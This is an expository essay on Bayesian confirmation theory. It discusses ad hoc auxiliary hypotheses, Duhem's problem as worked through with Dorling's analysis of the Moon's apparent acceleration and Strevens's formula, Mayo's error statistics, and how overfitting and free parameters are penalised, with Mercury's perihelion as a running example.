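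Suppose each wish had a probability of 0.5 and was independent of the others. The probability of all four would be 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Wilcox gives the four facts together a probability of 0.2 if species evolved, so special creation fails his test. If the two theories started out equally probable and were the only options, the probability of special creation would fall from 50 to about 24 per cent. The value of 0.5 is probably too high, because God could have arranged the bones of mammals in many other ways.

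The argument depends heavily on the wishes being unrelated. Suppose that a God who had one of them would have each of the others with a probability of 0.9. Then all four have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.36, and special creation passes. It would therefore help its defenders to find a single purpose behind all four facts. God might have wanted species to look as if they had descended from common ancestors, but this explanation has the same problem as the planted fossils. In Darwin's theory, descent with gradual modification alone already leads us to expect all four facts.

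Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the creationist's auxiliaries. Wilcox reports that Sober objects to their lack of independent justification, while Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan reply that auxiliaries can be legitimate without it and that special creation fails because it doesn't unify the facts. Wilcox explains both objections in terms of probability. Independent evidence for the claims about God's wishes would make those claims more probable, so it matters without being a strict requirement. A theory that unifies the facts has fewer uncertain claims whose probabilities must be multiplied together.

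### Not counting the cost

A revision can lower a theory's probability without anyone having reasoned badly. The philosopher Lydia McGrew, in *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014), therefore distinguishes "formal" from "argumentative" ad hocness. An added hypothesis A* is formally ad hoc if theory T needs it to deal with evidence E, A* was improbable given T, and the denial of T needs no similarly improbable addition. E then lowers the probability of T. Argumentative ad hocness is the mistake of adopting A* while remaining as confident of T as before. McGrew calls this mistake "not counting the cost".

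Suppose Hicks's creationist was 99 per cent sure of a young earth before he heard about fossils, and accepts Wilcox's other numbers. He makes McGrew's mistake if he stays at 99 per cent. If he drops to 66 per cent, he has allowed for the improbability of the added hypothesis, although we may still think 99 per cent was far too high to start with.

Wilcox's figures for Uranus show that a revision can be probable even when the theory it is meant to save has become less probable. He supposes that a scientist begins 99 per cent confident of Newton's theory and about 7 per cent confident that there is another planet of the right kind to disturb Uranus's orbit. Learning of the irregularities in the orbit lowers the scientist's confidence in Newton's theory to 94.7 per cent and raises confidence in the planet to about 74 per cent. Wilcox calls the new planet ad hoc at this stage because Newton's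 theory has lost some probability. Once someone finds the planet, confidence in Newton's theory rises to 99.9 per cent and Wilcox no longer calls the planet ad hoc.

It seems better to say that needing this hypothesis lowered the probability of Newton's theory than to call the hypothesis ad hoc in the critical sense. A 74 per cent chance of finding a planet is an excellent reason to look for one. Wilcox's verdict also depends on how confident the scientist was of an outer planet beforehand. If that figure had been 95 per cent, the irregularities would have raised the probability of Newton's theory from 99 to 99.5 per cent.

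McGrew also rejects the condition that a hypothesis is ad hoc only if A* or T ends up with a probability of 0.5 or less. In the Uranus example both end up well above 0.5, yet Newton's theory has still lost probability. The condition probably seemed attractive because there is nothing wrong with believing a theory and an auxiliary that are both still probable. But that defends the person who believes them, and it doesn't show that the theory was revised without losing probability.

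In a December 2025 blog post, McGrew returned to the subject with the example of people who deny the moon landing. If nobody had landed on the moon, we would most probably have no film of a landing and no interviews with astronauts. A conspiracy to fake this evidence would explain why we have it, but such a conspiracy is very improbable even if nobody landed. The evidence therefore still counts strongly against the denial as a whole.

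The blogger bblais, in *How to Inflate your Bayes Factor with Nothing*, objects that this way of comparing hypotheses can make evidence look more decisive than it is. In one example, an event has a prior probability of 1 per cent. There is a 5 per cent chance of an alternative, say a fake, that could also produce the evidence, and a 94 per cent chance of neither. The evidence is certain if the event happened, has a probability of 50 per cent if it was faked, and is impossible otherwise. If the event did not happen, the probability of the evidence is (0.05 × 0.5)/0.99, or about 2.5 per cent, so the evidence favours the event by about 40 to 1. But the event started at odds of 1 to 99, so its probability rises only to about 29 per cent.

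Comparing the event directly with the fake gives the same answer. The evidence is twice as probable given the event as given the fake, but the fake was five times as probable beforehand, so the odds of the event against the fake are 2 to 5. McGrew and bblais are both right about the arithmetic. The calculation can include the improbability of a fake either as a weight in the average or as a prior probability, but it must include it exactly once. Someone who denies the event might leave it out by combining the full 99 per cent prior for "it didn't happen" with the 50 per cent likelihood that belongs only to the fake. The event would then seem to have a probability of 2 per cent instead of 29.

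### Who sets the probability of the auxiliary?

A creationist could reply that P(A*|T) is 0.5, and Wilcox's test would then give no reason to object to the claim that the fossils were planted. Wilcox admits this and says his own numbers are only illustrations. He offers a way to work out what follows from the probabilities people assign.

He does think we can criticize such probabilities. We can ask whether the person considered all the relevant evidence, and whether their method of arriving at the figure has a good record. For example, we can check whether the things they call 10 per cent probable happen about one time in ten. This works well for claims about prawns and rashes, but is much harder to apply to claims about the wishes of God, because nobody has a list of past predictions about them to check.

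Still, the creationist's other beliefs limit the value he can reasonably give P(A*|T). Wilcox suggests that a creationist who had never heard of fossils might be quite confident that a loving God would not mislead people so badly about the age of the earth. People also don't need to agree on the exact value. Someone who puts it at 0.1 and someone who puts it at 0.001 disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both should conclude that the fossils count against a young earth.

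Hindsight makes P(A*|T) especially easy to overestimate. After the discovery of fossils, a creationist can correctly say, "If the earth is young, God almost certainly planted them." That is the probability of A* given both T and E, which is close to 1 in the worked example, whereas P(A*|T) is 0.01. If he uses the higher number by mistake, the product in Wilcox's test is about 1 and the planted-fossil hypothesis passes. So would any other auxiliary that is the only way to reconcile T with E, including Velikovsky's claim that humanity repressed its memory of the comets.

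To avoid this, people have to estimate P(A*|T) as if they had not yet learned E. This is hard to do honestly for something as familiar as dinosaurs. It may help to ask what people who believed in a young earth would have expected to dig up if no one had yet found a fossil or, in the case of an experiment, to ask someone who has not heard the result.

### One auxiliary or all of them

Even with the right probabilities, A* can fail Wilcox's test when E does not lower the probability of T. If A* passes the test against the denial of T, then E cannot lower the probability of T, because P(E|T) is an average over the auxiliaries and is at least as large as A*'s contribution to it. But if A* fails, E may still not lower the probability of T, because other auxiliaries also contribute to P(E|T).

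A creationist might have three mutually exclusive explanations of the fossils. Each has a probability of 0.2 given a young earth and, if true, would make the fossils certain. Each fails Wilcox's test because 0.2 is less than 0.5. Together, however, they give the fossils a probability of 0.6 on a young earth, which is more than 0.5, so belief in a young earth rises from 50 per cent to about 55. These numbers are absurdly favourable to the creationist, but the example shows that testing auxiliaries one at a time can make a theory look worse off than it is.

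Whether A* passes the test also depends on how precisely someone describes it. In 1846, the hypothesis "there is a planet beyond Uranus with the mass and orbit that Le Verrier calculated" was much less probable than "there is some planet beyond Uranus that disturbs its motion". The precise version could therefore fail when the vague one passed. P(E|T) is the same for both, because it averages over every planet that might have caused the irregularities. This is why the errors in Le Verrier's figures for Neptune did not count against Newton's theory.

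## When should the auxiliary take the blame and when the theory?

We can use the averaging rule to work out how far a failed prediction should lower confidence in the theory and in the auxiliary, and so divide the blame between them. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, discusses a nineteenth-century case in which astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that the Earth turns at a steady rate.

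### The Moon that seemed to speed up

Ancient records of eclipses suggest that the Moon has been going round the Earth faster and faster. Edmond Halley noticed this in 1695, and Richard Dunthorne estimated the acceleration in 1749. After one century the Moon is about 10 arcseconds ahead of where it would be at a steady speed. The lead grows with the square of the time, so after twenty centuries it is 10 × 20², or 4,000 arcseconds, which is more than twice the width of the full Moon.

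In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to explain this acceleration with Newton's theory. On average, the Sun's pull slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon, and the effect is stronger when the Earth's orbit is more elongated. The other planets are gradually making that orbit rounder, so the effect is shrinking and the Moon is moving closer to the Earth and orbiting faster. Laplace's calculation gave the whole observed acceleration, and astronomers saw it as a great triumph for Newton.

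In 1853 Adams showed in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* that Laplace's explanation of the Moon's acceleration was "essentially incomplete". The Sun pulls the Moon forwards along its orbit in some parts of the month and backwards in others, and Laplace had assumed that these effects cancel out. They would if the Earth's orbit kept its shape, but the shape is changing, so they don't quite cancel. Adams's first correction reduced the calculated acceleration by 1.66 arcseconds. Fuller calculations reduced it further, until Newton's theory accounted for only about 6 of the 10 arcseconds observed.

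Astronomers argued about this for several years before they accepted that Adams was right. In the 1860s Charles-Eugène Delaunay and William Ferrel independently suggested that the error came from the clock astronomers used, the Earth's rotation. If tidal friction is slowing that rotation, the days are getting longer, and anyone who treats them as equal will think the Moon is speeding up. Delaunay gave a public lecture in Paris on the slowing of the Earth, *Première Conférence du 3 avril 1866*.

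Dorling calls the episode an almost perfect controlled experiment. The observations stayed the same, but because of Laplace's mistake they seemed first to support Newton's theory and later to contradict it. Astronomers treated the apparent success as a triumph but the later failure as a minor embarrassment. Dorling argues that a perfectly rational person could have reacted the same way, although the reaction looks like prejudice and many commentators have used such cases to argue that scientists are dogmatic.

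### Dorling's calculation

Let T be Newton's theory and E the observed acceleration of the Moon. The auxiliary, A, is that nothing changes the Earth's rotation enough to alter the Moon's apparent acceleration by more than about 10 per cent. T and A together contradict E. Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer of the time was 90 per cent confident of T and 60 per cent confident of A, and that the two were independent.

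There are four possibilities, and he needs the probability of E on each:

1. If T and A are both true, E is impossible.
2. If T is true and A is false, something unknown is changing the Earth's rotation. It could produce an effect of either sign and of many sizes, so Dorling gives it a chance of 1 in 20 of having the right sign and being accurate to 10 per cent.
3. If both are false, the same unknown influence is at work, and the chance is again 1 in 20.
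4. If T is false and A is true, some rival theory of motion or gravity has to explain E without help. Most of the serious rivals had laws that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and such laws produce no lasting acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel do produce one, but it is far too large unless gravity travels enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore gives only 2 per cent of the probability of the rivals to theories that could produce an effect of roughly the right kind. These also need the 1 in 20 chance of getting the size right, which makes 1 in 1,000.

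Multiplying each prior by the probability of E gives:

| | Prior | Probability of E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| T and A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. Of the remaining cases, the theory T is true only in the second, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.018/0.02006, or 0.897. The auxiliary A is true only in the third, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.00006/0.02006, or 0.003.

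If Laplace's result had been correct, T and A would have implied E, so the first row would have a probability of 1 instead of 0. With the other numbers unchanged, confidence in Newton's theory would have risen from 90 to about 99.6 per cent. It can therefore be rational for a success to raise confidence in a theory a lot and for a failure to lower it only slightly. But the loss was tiny here only because the rivals could not explain the Moon's acceleration either. Some other possible results would have lowered confidence in Newton's theory much more.

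The precision of the observation doesn't affect how much of the blame falls on the theory and how much on the auxiliary. If the 1 in 20 were 1 in 2, every product in the table would be ten times as large, but the final probabilities would stay the same.

A would have taken most of the blame even if it had started out more probable than T. Dorling shows this by raising the prior of A to 99 per cent and leaving T at 90. T then falls to 75 per cent, but A falls to about 16, mainly because only a small share of T's rivals could explain the result.

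### When the rivals expected the result

Dorling contrasts the Moon with two cases from Karl Marx and Sigmund Freud. As Dorling reads him, Marx predicted that workers under capitalism would become poorer in the long run, but they became richer. A defender of Marx could say that workers gained more power than he expected, that employers were kinder, or that capitalists read his book and changed their behavior. But Marx also predicted a revolution, which required him to be almost certain that none of these things would happen. Nearly every rival theory led people to expect rising living standards.

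Suppose a Marxist is 90 per cent confident in Marx's theory and 95 per cent confident in the auxiliary assumption that nothing will stop workers from getting poorer. Even if living standards are certain to rise whenever the auxiliary is false, the probability that they rise if the theory is true is only 5 per cent. If that probability is close to 1 on the rival theories, the odds on Marx's theory fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.45 to 1, a probability of about 31 per cent. Scholars disagree about whether Marx predicted an absolute fall in living standards, but the calculation applies to anyone who did.

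In the other case, Freud inferred from a patient's childhood dream of white wolves that the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular position. (Dorling calls the patient Little Hans, but the dream was that of another of Freud's patients, the Wolf Man.) In Dorling's telling, the parents denied it, and a Freudian could reply that they had repressed the memory. Repression might explain the denial, but if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest, we should expect them to deny it without any added hypothesis.

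Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used the same method in their 1989 book *Scientific Reasoning* to explain why chemists kept Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights despite the awkward measurements of chlorine. Their auxiliary is the assumption that the chlorine was pure and the measurements accurate. They start with Dorling's priors, 0.9 for the hypothesis and 0.6 for the auxiliary, and suppose that the measured weight is twice as probable if Prout was right and the auxiliary false as it is if Prout was wrong. The probability of Prout's hypothesis then falls only to about 88 per cent, while that of the auxiliary falls to about 7 per cent. The rival hypotheses predict the result poorly here too, though not nearly as poorly as in the case of the Moon.

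A failed prediction can even support the theory if its rivals fit the result badly enough. Dorling's example is the Einstein-de Haas experiment, in which a hanging iron cylinder twists when magnetized. Physicists expected the twist because they thought magnetism came from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The cylinder did twist, but careful measurements differed from the prediction by a factor of 2, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the difference.

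Suppose the chance of a mysterious influence of this kind was 1 in 1,000, but the chance of such a twist was 1 in 10,000 if magnetism had nothing to do with circulating currents. The result is then ten times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, even though the theory got the number wrong. Physicists later found that most of iron's magnetism comes from electron spin, which is not a circulating current and which also explains the factor of 2. Nobody had considered this rival explanation, so the estimate of 1 in 10,000 was much too low.

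### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens wanted an account that needs fewer numbers. Suppose all we learn from a failed prediction is that T and A are not both true. His formula for the new probability of T, which he writes as Q(T), is

Q(T) = P(T)[1 − P(A|T)] / [1 − P(A|T)P(T)]

The numerator is the prior probability that T is true and A is false. The denominator is the prior probability that T and A are not both true. So the formula removes the one refuted combination and leaves the others in the same proportions.

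On this formula, T loses some probability unless it was already certain or A was impossible given T. It loses more if A was probable, because A is then less likely to be the mistake, and less if T was very probable. Swapping T and A in the formula gives the new probability of A.

Strevens uses this to distinguish a "glorious" rescue from a "desperate" one. In a glorious rescue, the theory, T, is much better supported than the auxiliary, A. For Newton's theory and the assumption that there was no planet beyond Uranus, reasonable probabilities might be 95 per cent and 50 per cent. If the two are independent, a failed prediction lowers T to about 90 per cent and A to about 5. The alternatives to A, including an unseen planet, rise from 50 to about 95 per cent, so it makes sense to look for such a planet.

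In a desperate rescue, the auxiliary is better supported than the theory. Suppose we give Velikovsky's theory of giant comets a probability of 5 per cent, which is generous, and give 95 per cent to the assumption that people would have recorded such a catastrophe. When we find no records, the theory falls to about 0.3 per cent and the auxiliary stays at almost 95. Velikovsky could still claim that humanity repressed the memory, but the missing records make that hardly more probable than it was before.

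### Reversing the priors

In the case of the Moon's acceleration, Dorling and Strevens both assign most of the blame to the auxiliary. With priors of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability to 0.78 and the auxiliary's to 0.13. The theory's probability falls further than in Dorling's calculation.

They disagree sharply if we exchange the priors. Suppose an astronomer is 60 per cent confident of Newton's theory and 90 per cent confident that the Earth's rotation is steady enough, and treats the two as independent. Strevens's formula gives

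Q(T) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13

One calculation lowers the probability of the auxiliary, the assumption of a steady Earth, only to 0.78, which implies that the astronomer should give up Newton's theory. Dorling's calculation also assumes that 2 per cent of rivals can explain the result, but it leaves the theory at about 0.56 and cuts the auxiliary to 0.067, so the astronomer should give up the steady Earth instead.

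The difference lies in what each calculation includes. Strevens isolates the effect of refuting the pair, while Dorling also counts how badly the rivals do at explaining the particular value that astronomers observed. In odds form, the complete result is

new odds on T = [P(T and not-A) / P(not-T)] × [P(E|T and not-A) / P(E|not-T)]

For the reversed priors, the first factor, the odds given by Strevens's formula, is 0.06/0.40, or 0.15 to 1. The second factor is the probability of E if T is true and A is false, divided by its probability if T is false. The former is 0.05 and the latter is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059, so the ratio is about 8.5. Multiplying the two factors gives odds on T of 1.27 to 1, which is equivalent to Dorling's probability of 0.56.

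The answer changes a great deal with the share of the rivals that could explain the Moon's acceleration while leaving the Earth's rotation steady. For the reversed priors, Dorling's method gives:

| Share of rivals that can explain E | T, starting from 60% | A, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | 7% |
| 10% | 44% | 26% |
| 50% | 21% | 64% |
| 100% | 13% | 78% |

In the last row, the rivals explain E just as well as a fault in the auxiliary would, and the two accounts agree. Dorling says this is usual in a crucial experiment, where scientists choose a test for which a theory and its main rival predict different results.

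Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman criticized Strevens in 2005 for relying on an idealization that is much stronger than it looks. His formula gives the whole effect of the evidence only if E is as probable when T is true and A is false as it is when T is false. The second factor in the equation above must then equal 1. Scientists often have no reason to expect that, and it is clearly wrong in the case of the Moon. Fitelson and Waterman concluded that Strevens had oversimplified Duhem's problem.

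Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate the part of the effect that comes from refuting T and A together, and that the evidence may also bear on T in other ways. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as an answer to that narrower question, but anyone deciding how confident to be in a theory needs the whole effect. An astronomer who knew the size of the Moon's acceleration and that the rivals could not explain it would be ignoring evidence by stopping at 0.13. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two models and also favours Dorling's.

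Strevens's formula still has an advantage when nobody can say how well the rival theories predict the evidence. Dorling's 2 per cent has to cover theories that no one has thought of as well as those astronomers knew. A follower of Newton could have used the same low figure for Mercury in 1859, since no known rival predicted the extra motion of its perihelion. Dorling's method would then have placed most of the blame on an auxiliary, but general relativity later showed that the fault was in Newton's theory.

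### Finding the fault instead of weighing beliefs

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares Dorling's calculation to a homework problem in which we know the conclusion scientists reached and have to find probabilities that lead to it. Someone who swaps the theory T and the auxiliary A throughout, including in the probabilities of the evidence, will reach the opposite conclusion by an equally valid calculation. In her view, Duhem's problem of locating the mistake therefore returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

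She finds several of the numbers hard to justify. Giving Newton's theory a probability of 90 per cent leaves only 10 per cent for all other theories combined, including those nobody has proposed. She also doubts that we can say how a nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet on the size of an effect before anyone had discovered it. She quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought that to estimate the probability of the evidence given all possible rival theories, we would have to "predict the future course of the history of science".

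The high prior is the less serious problem. If the astronomer had started at 50 per cent instead of 90, Newton's theory would have fallen only to 49. Salmon's objection is harder to answer, because Dorling's conclusion depends on only a small share of the rivals being able to explain the result. Dorling checked that his conclusion still holds when the priors change a lot, but the last table shows that it doesn't when that share changes a lot.

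Mayo also thinks that Dorling's final figure overstates the case against the auxiliary. A probability of 0.003 implies good evidence that the auxiliary is false. But an unexplained discrepancy in the Moon's motion, along with weak evidence that the Earth turns steadily, seems to mean only that we can't rule out that it is false. Rejecting Newton's theory on that basis would be a mistake, but we wouldn't yet know that the Earth was slowing down.

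Mayo's alternative, which she calls error statistics, is to test the auxiliary separately. A claim passes a severe test if it passes a test that it would very probably have failed had it been false. We may blame the theory only after severe tests have ruled out a relevant error in the auxiliary, and we may blame the auxiliary only if the claim that it is false has passed a severe test. Until one of these happens, we can leave the question open. In a later article, *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo again argues that researchers can test auxiliaries separately in this way.

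Mayo's example is the eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to measure how far its gravity bends their light. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun, and a calculation from Newton's theory gave half that. The photographs from one telescope in Brazil gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. Arthur Eddington and others argued that the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that reflected light into the telescope. The dispute was about whether the data from the photographs showed signs of this distortion. Eddington already believed Einstein's theory, which made his opponents suspicious, but Mayo points out that nobody treated the strength of his belief as evidence.

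Astronomers later found separate evidence about the Earth's rotation. If the days are getting longer, everything in the sky should seem to speed up in proportion to how fast it moves. The Moon moves across the stars about 13 times as fast as the Sun, so a change in the Earth's rotation should shift the Sun's apparent position about a thirteenth as much as the Moon's. The comparison is less simple for the long-term acceleration, because the tides also slow the Moon itself. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that the Sun, Mercury and Venus had irregularities that matched the Moon's in this proportion. An error in the theory of the Moon could not explain why the other bodies showed them too, so this was evidence that the Earth's rotation was unsteady. Atomic clocks have since let scientists measure changes in the length of the day directly.

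A Bayesian can accept all this and put the results of the separate tests into Bayes' rule as further evidence. Mayo's objection is then mainly to the invented numbers, and she is right that scientists settled these disputes by looking for more evidence. But Delaunay's contemporaries had no direct way to check the Earth's rotation, and they still had to decide whether to work on the tides or on a new law of gravity. It mattered to that decision that the known rivals to Newton's theory could not explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling's calculation explains well why they looked at the Earth first, even if his figure of 0.003 is too confident about what they would find.

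Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, finds that research on gravity had long followed a rule close to Mayo's. Astronomers used each discrepancy to look for a physical detail they had left out, which had to have other effects they could check. A discrepancy counted against Newton's theory only when they could not find such a cause. Of all the widely recognized discrepancies in the centuries after Newton, Smith says, only Mercury's met that condition. Astronomers had checked the mass of Venus and looked for Vulcan, and each auxiliary they ruled out as the cause gave them more reason to suspect the law of gravity.

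## Why does a theory adjusted to fit a result gain less from it?

Asaph Hall set the exponent in his law of gravity to give Mercury an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century, but he could have set it to give 20 or 80. Einstein had nothing to adjust. Mercury's orbit would have been better evidence for Einstein's theory than for Hall's even if Hall's law had not failed for the Moon. Some philosophers and statisticians explain the difference by simplicity, and others by how people build theories.

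### Three kinds of simplicity

People who call a theory simple may mean that it posits few entities, makes few independent assumptions, or has few free parameters. A theory can be simple in one of these ways and complicated in another. Le Verrier's ring around the Sun contained many small bodies, but he needed only one main assumption to explain Mercury's motion. The creationist who explains Darwin's four facts posits a single God but needs a separate wish for each fact. Hall added a free parameter to Newton's theory but no new entity. The new planet beyond Uranus was one entity with seven free parameters, six for its orbit and its position in that orbit, and one for its mass.

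The best-known rule about simplicity is Ockham's razor. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, translate William of Ockham's version as "Plurality must not be posited without necessity", which doesn't specify what there should be fewer of. Extra independent assumptions, such as the creationist's separate wishes, lower a theory's probability. The number of entities matters much less. Once astronomers know that asteroids exist, a theory with a thousand more of them may be no less probable than one with ten more. Free parameters are harder to assess, because a theory that leaves a number open seems to claim less than one that fixes it, and so to have less chance of being wrong.

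### Fitting the noise

The trouble with free parameters is easiest to see when someone draws a curve through measurements that contain errors. Suppose a spring stretches by exactly 10 millimetres for each kilogram hung on it. Someone hangs 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms on it and, because of small errors, measures 11, 19, 31 and 39 millimetres. No straight line passes through all four points. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, does, but it predicts that 5 kilograms will stretch the spring by only 35 millimetres. The best straight line predicts 49, and the true value is 50. Statisticians say the cubic overfits the data, because its shape follows the errors as well as the behaviour of the spring.

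Jefferys and Berger use one of Galileo's experiments as an example. In 1608 he released a ball from different heights on a sloping plane and measured how far it flew horizontally after leaving the plane. Seven of his distances survive in a notebook. A quadratic curve passes close to all seven points, and a sixth-degree polynomial, which has seven adjustable numbers, passes through them exactly. But the sixth-degree polynomial is reliable only very near the measured points and gives implausible distances for greater heights.

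The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out in the 1970s how to correct for overfitting, and the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied his criterion to scientific theories in 1994. It gives each type of curve a score:

score = ln L − k

L is the likelihood of the data on the best-fitting curve of that type, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The type with the highest score should predict new data best. On average, fitting the errors in the old data raises their log-likelihood by half a unit per parameter. It also lowers the log-likelihood of new data by half a unit per parameter, because the new data will have different errors. Subtracting 1 for each parameter corrects for both effects.

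If the errors in measuring the spring have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and follow the usual bell-shaped curve, ln L is minus half the sum of the squared misses, plus a constant that is the same for every curve. Leaving out the constant, the scores are:

| Type of curve | Parameters | Sum of squared misses | Score | Prediction for 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 1 | 3.87 | −2.9 | 49.7 mm |
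| Any straight line | 2 | 3.20 | −3.6 | 49.0 mm |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | −4.0 | 35.0 mm |

The line through zero has the worst fit and the best score. The scores are close because there are only four measurements.

The criterion allows adding parameters to save a theory. A new planet with seven parameters adds a penalty of 7 units. But if the old theory misses a single position of Uranus by 20 arcseconds, and the standard error of the measurement is 2 arcseconds, that miss alone adds (20/2)²/2, or 50 units. Astronomers had many such positions, so including the outer planet lowered the total penalty despite its seven parameters.

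### How probability penalises flexibility

Bayes' rule penalises a free parameter without any separate rule about simplicity. Suppose a measurement gives 43, with a standard error of 1. One theory predicts exactly 43. Its rival has a free parameter and could give any value from 0 to 100, all equally probable. For a quantity that varies continuously, we compare probability densities, which are probabilities per unit:

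Theory that predicts 43: 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40
Theory that allows 0 to 100: 1/100 = 0.01

The measurement favours the first theory by about 40 to 1. If the measurement had been 47, its probability density under the first theory would have been about 0.00013, and the result would have favoured the flexible theory by about 75 to 1.

After the measurement, someone can make the rival fit perfectly by setting its parameter to 43. But the parameter could have had many other values, and most of them made a measurement of 43 practically impossible. The averaging rule applies here too, with each parameter value as a separate auxiliary. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a course text, splits a flexible theory's result into two factors. The first is how well the theory fits with its best parameter value, which for the rival is 0.40, the same as for the first theory. The second is the "Ockham factor",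 the range of values that fit the data divided by the range that was possible beforehand. Here it is √(2π)/100, or about 1 in 40.

The penalty therefore depends on the range we start with. If the rival had allowed only values from 40 to 50, the measurement would have favoured the first theory by 4 to 1. With a range from 0 to 1,000, the ratio would have been 400 to 1. A critic can make a flexible theory look very bad by claiming that its parameter could have been almost anything.

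### Mercury again

Jefferys and Berger tried to address this problem when they compared general relativity with a theory they call "fudged Newtonian." Its adjustable quantity could be the mass of Vulcan, the amount of matter in a ring, or the exponent in the law of gravity. They took their data from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who still believed in a ring and argued against relativity. Poor gave Mercury's unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty that Jefferys and Berger convert to a standard deviation of 2.0. He gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9. Under general relativity, the probability density of the observed value is then about 0.16.

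For the Newtonian theory, they had to say what someone would have expected before seeing the data. They assumed that small departures from Newton's prediction were more probable than large ones and that the perihelion could move either way. A departure of 100 arcseconds a century would have noticeably affected Venus, the Earth and Mars. They therefore chose a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds a century. This curve gives the observed value a probability density of about 0.0056, so the observation favours general relativity by 28.6 to 1.

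The figure of 50 is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried every other width, and the ratio never fell below 27.76. A narrow curve makes an advance of 41.6 very unlikely, and a wide one spreads the probability over too many other values. They then dropped the assumption of a bell shape and required only that the curve be symmetric about zero and fall away on both sides. Even the shape most favourable to Newton gives odds of about 15 to 1 for Einstein.

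The assumption of symmetry is unfair to the ring hypothesis, though. A ring inside Mercury's orbit, in roughly the same plane, can only make the perihelion advance, so its defender need not give half the probability to backward motion. Correcting for this halves the ratios in Einstein's favour, to about 14 to 1 for the bell-shaped curve and 7.5 to 1 in the worst case. We also have to multiply any such ratio by the prior odds, so an astronomer who began at 100 to 1 against general relativity should still have doubted it if Mercury had been the only evidence.

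### When the truth is complicated

We can penalise extra parameters without assuming that nature is simple. Laplace's single cause for the Moon's apparent acceleration turned out to account for only part of it, and Anna's rash could come from prawns and a new detergent together. People who calculate tide tables add up dozens of cycles, because the distances and directions of the Moon and Sun change in many ways. A table based on one cycle would be simpler but much less accurate.

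Akaike's criterion can allow for many causes if there are enough data. Each parameter always lowers a curve's score by 1 unit, while the improvement in fit from including a real cause grows with more measurements. With few data, a curve that leaves out a real cause may score higher, because nobody can yet estimate the size of that cause's effect well. That curve may give the best predictions available and still be false. Someone who wants to know what causes a rash, and not just when the next one will come, therefore can't assume that the highest-scoring curve includes the right causes.

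The philosopher John Norton, in *Model Selection*, denies that any universal principle favours simplicity. He thinks that when simplicity seems to support a theory, the support really comes from background facts. This fits the examples. We expect a straight line for a lightly loaded spring because of what we know about springs, and many cycles in the tides because of what we know about the Moon and Sun. Flexible models can also predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new data well. This is puzzling only if we expect simpler models to predict better.

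### Does it matter who knew what, and when?

Many philosophers have thought that a theory gains more from predicting a result than from accommodating one already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He said that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, so a lucky guess gains nothing from coming first.

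Votsis (2013) objects in *Objectivity in confirmation* that if it mattered when a result became known, Mercury's orbit would be poor evidence for general relativity, because astronomers had known about the unexplained advance of its perihelion for more than fifty years. Elie Zahar had proposed a way round this objection in 1973, which Worrall developed further. On their view, support depends on whether the scientist used the result to build the theory, so a known result can count in full if the scientist did not use it.

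Mercury is an awkward example for this view too. Votsis mentions two letters in which Einstein wrote that he had used Mercury's motion to choose between versions of his theory. If how a theory was constructed determined how much support it gets, these letters would weaken the case for general relativity. That seems wrong, because the theory gives the same figure for Mercury whatever Einstein was thinking when he wrote it.

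Schindler points out that Worrall has defended two different views as if they were one. On the first, it matters whether the scientist used the result, and on the second, whether the theory has a free parameter that the result could fix. Einstein's letters are relevant only to the first. The second view is more plausible, and it agrees with the probability calculation, which ignores intentions and gives the flexible theory less support because it allowed so many values.

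Worrall illustrates the parameter view with light from a sodium lamp, which produces bright and dark bands after passing through two slits. The wavelength of sodium light doesn't follow from the wave theory of light, so physicists calculate it from the bands. The bands then support a particular wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. If physicists then use that wavelength to correctly predict the bands from a single slit, those new bands support the wave theory itself.

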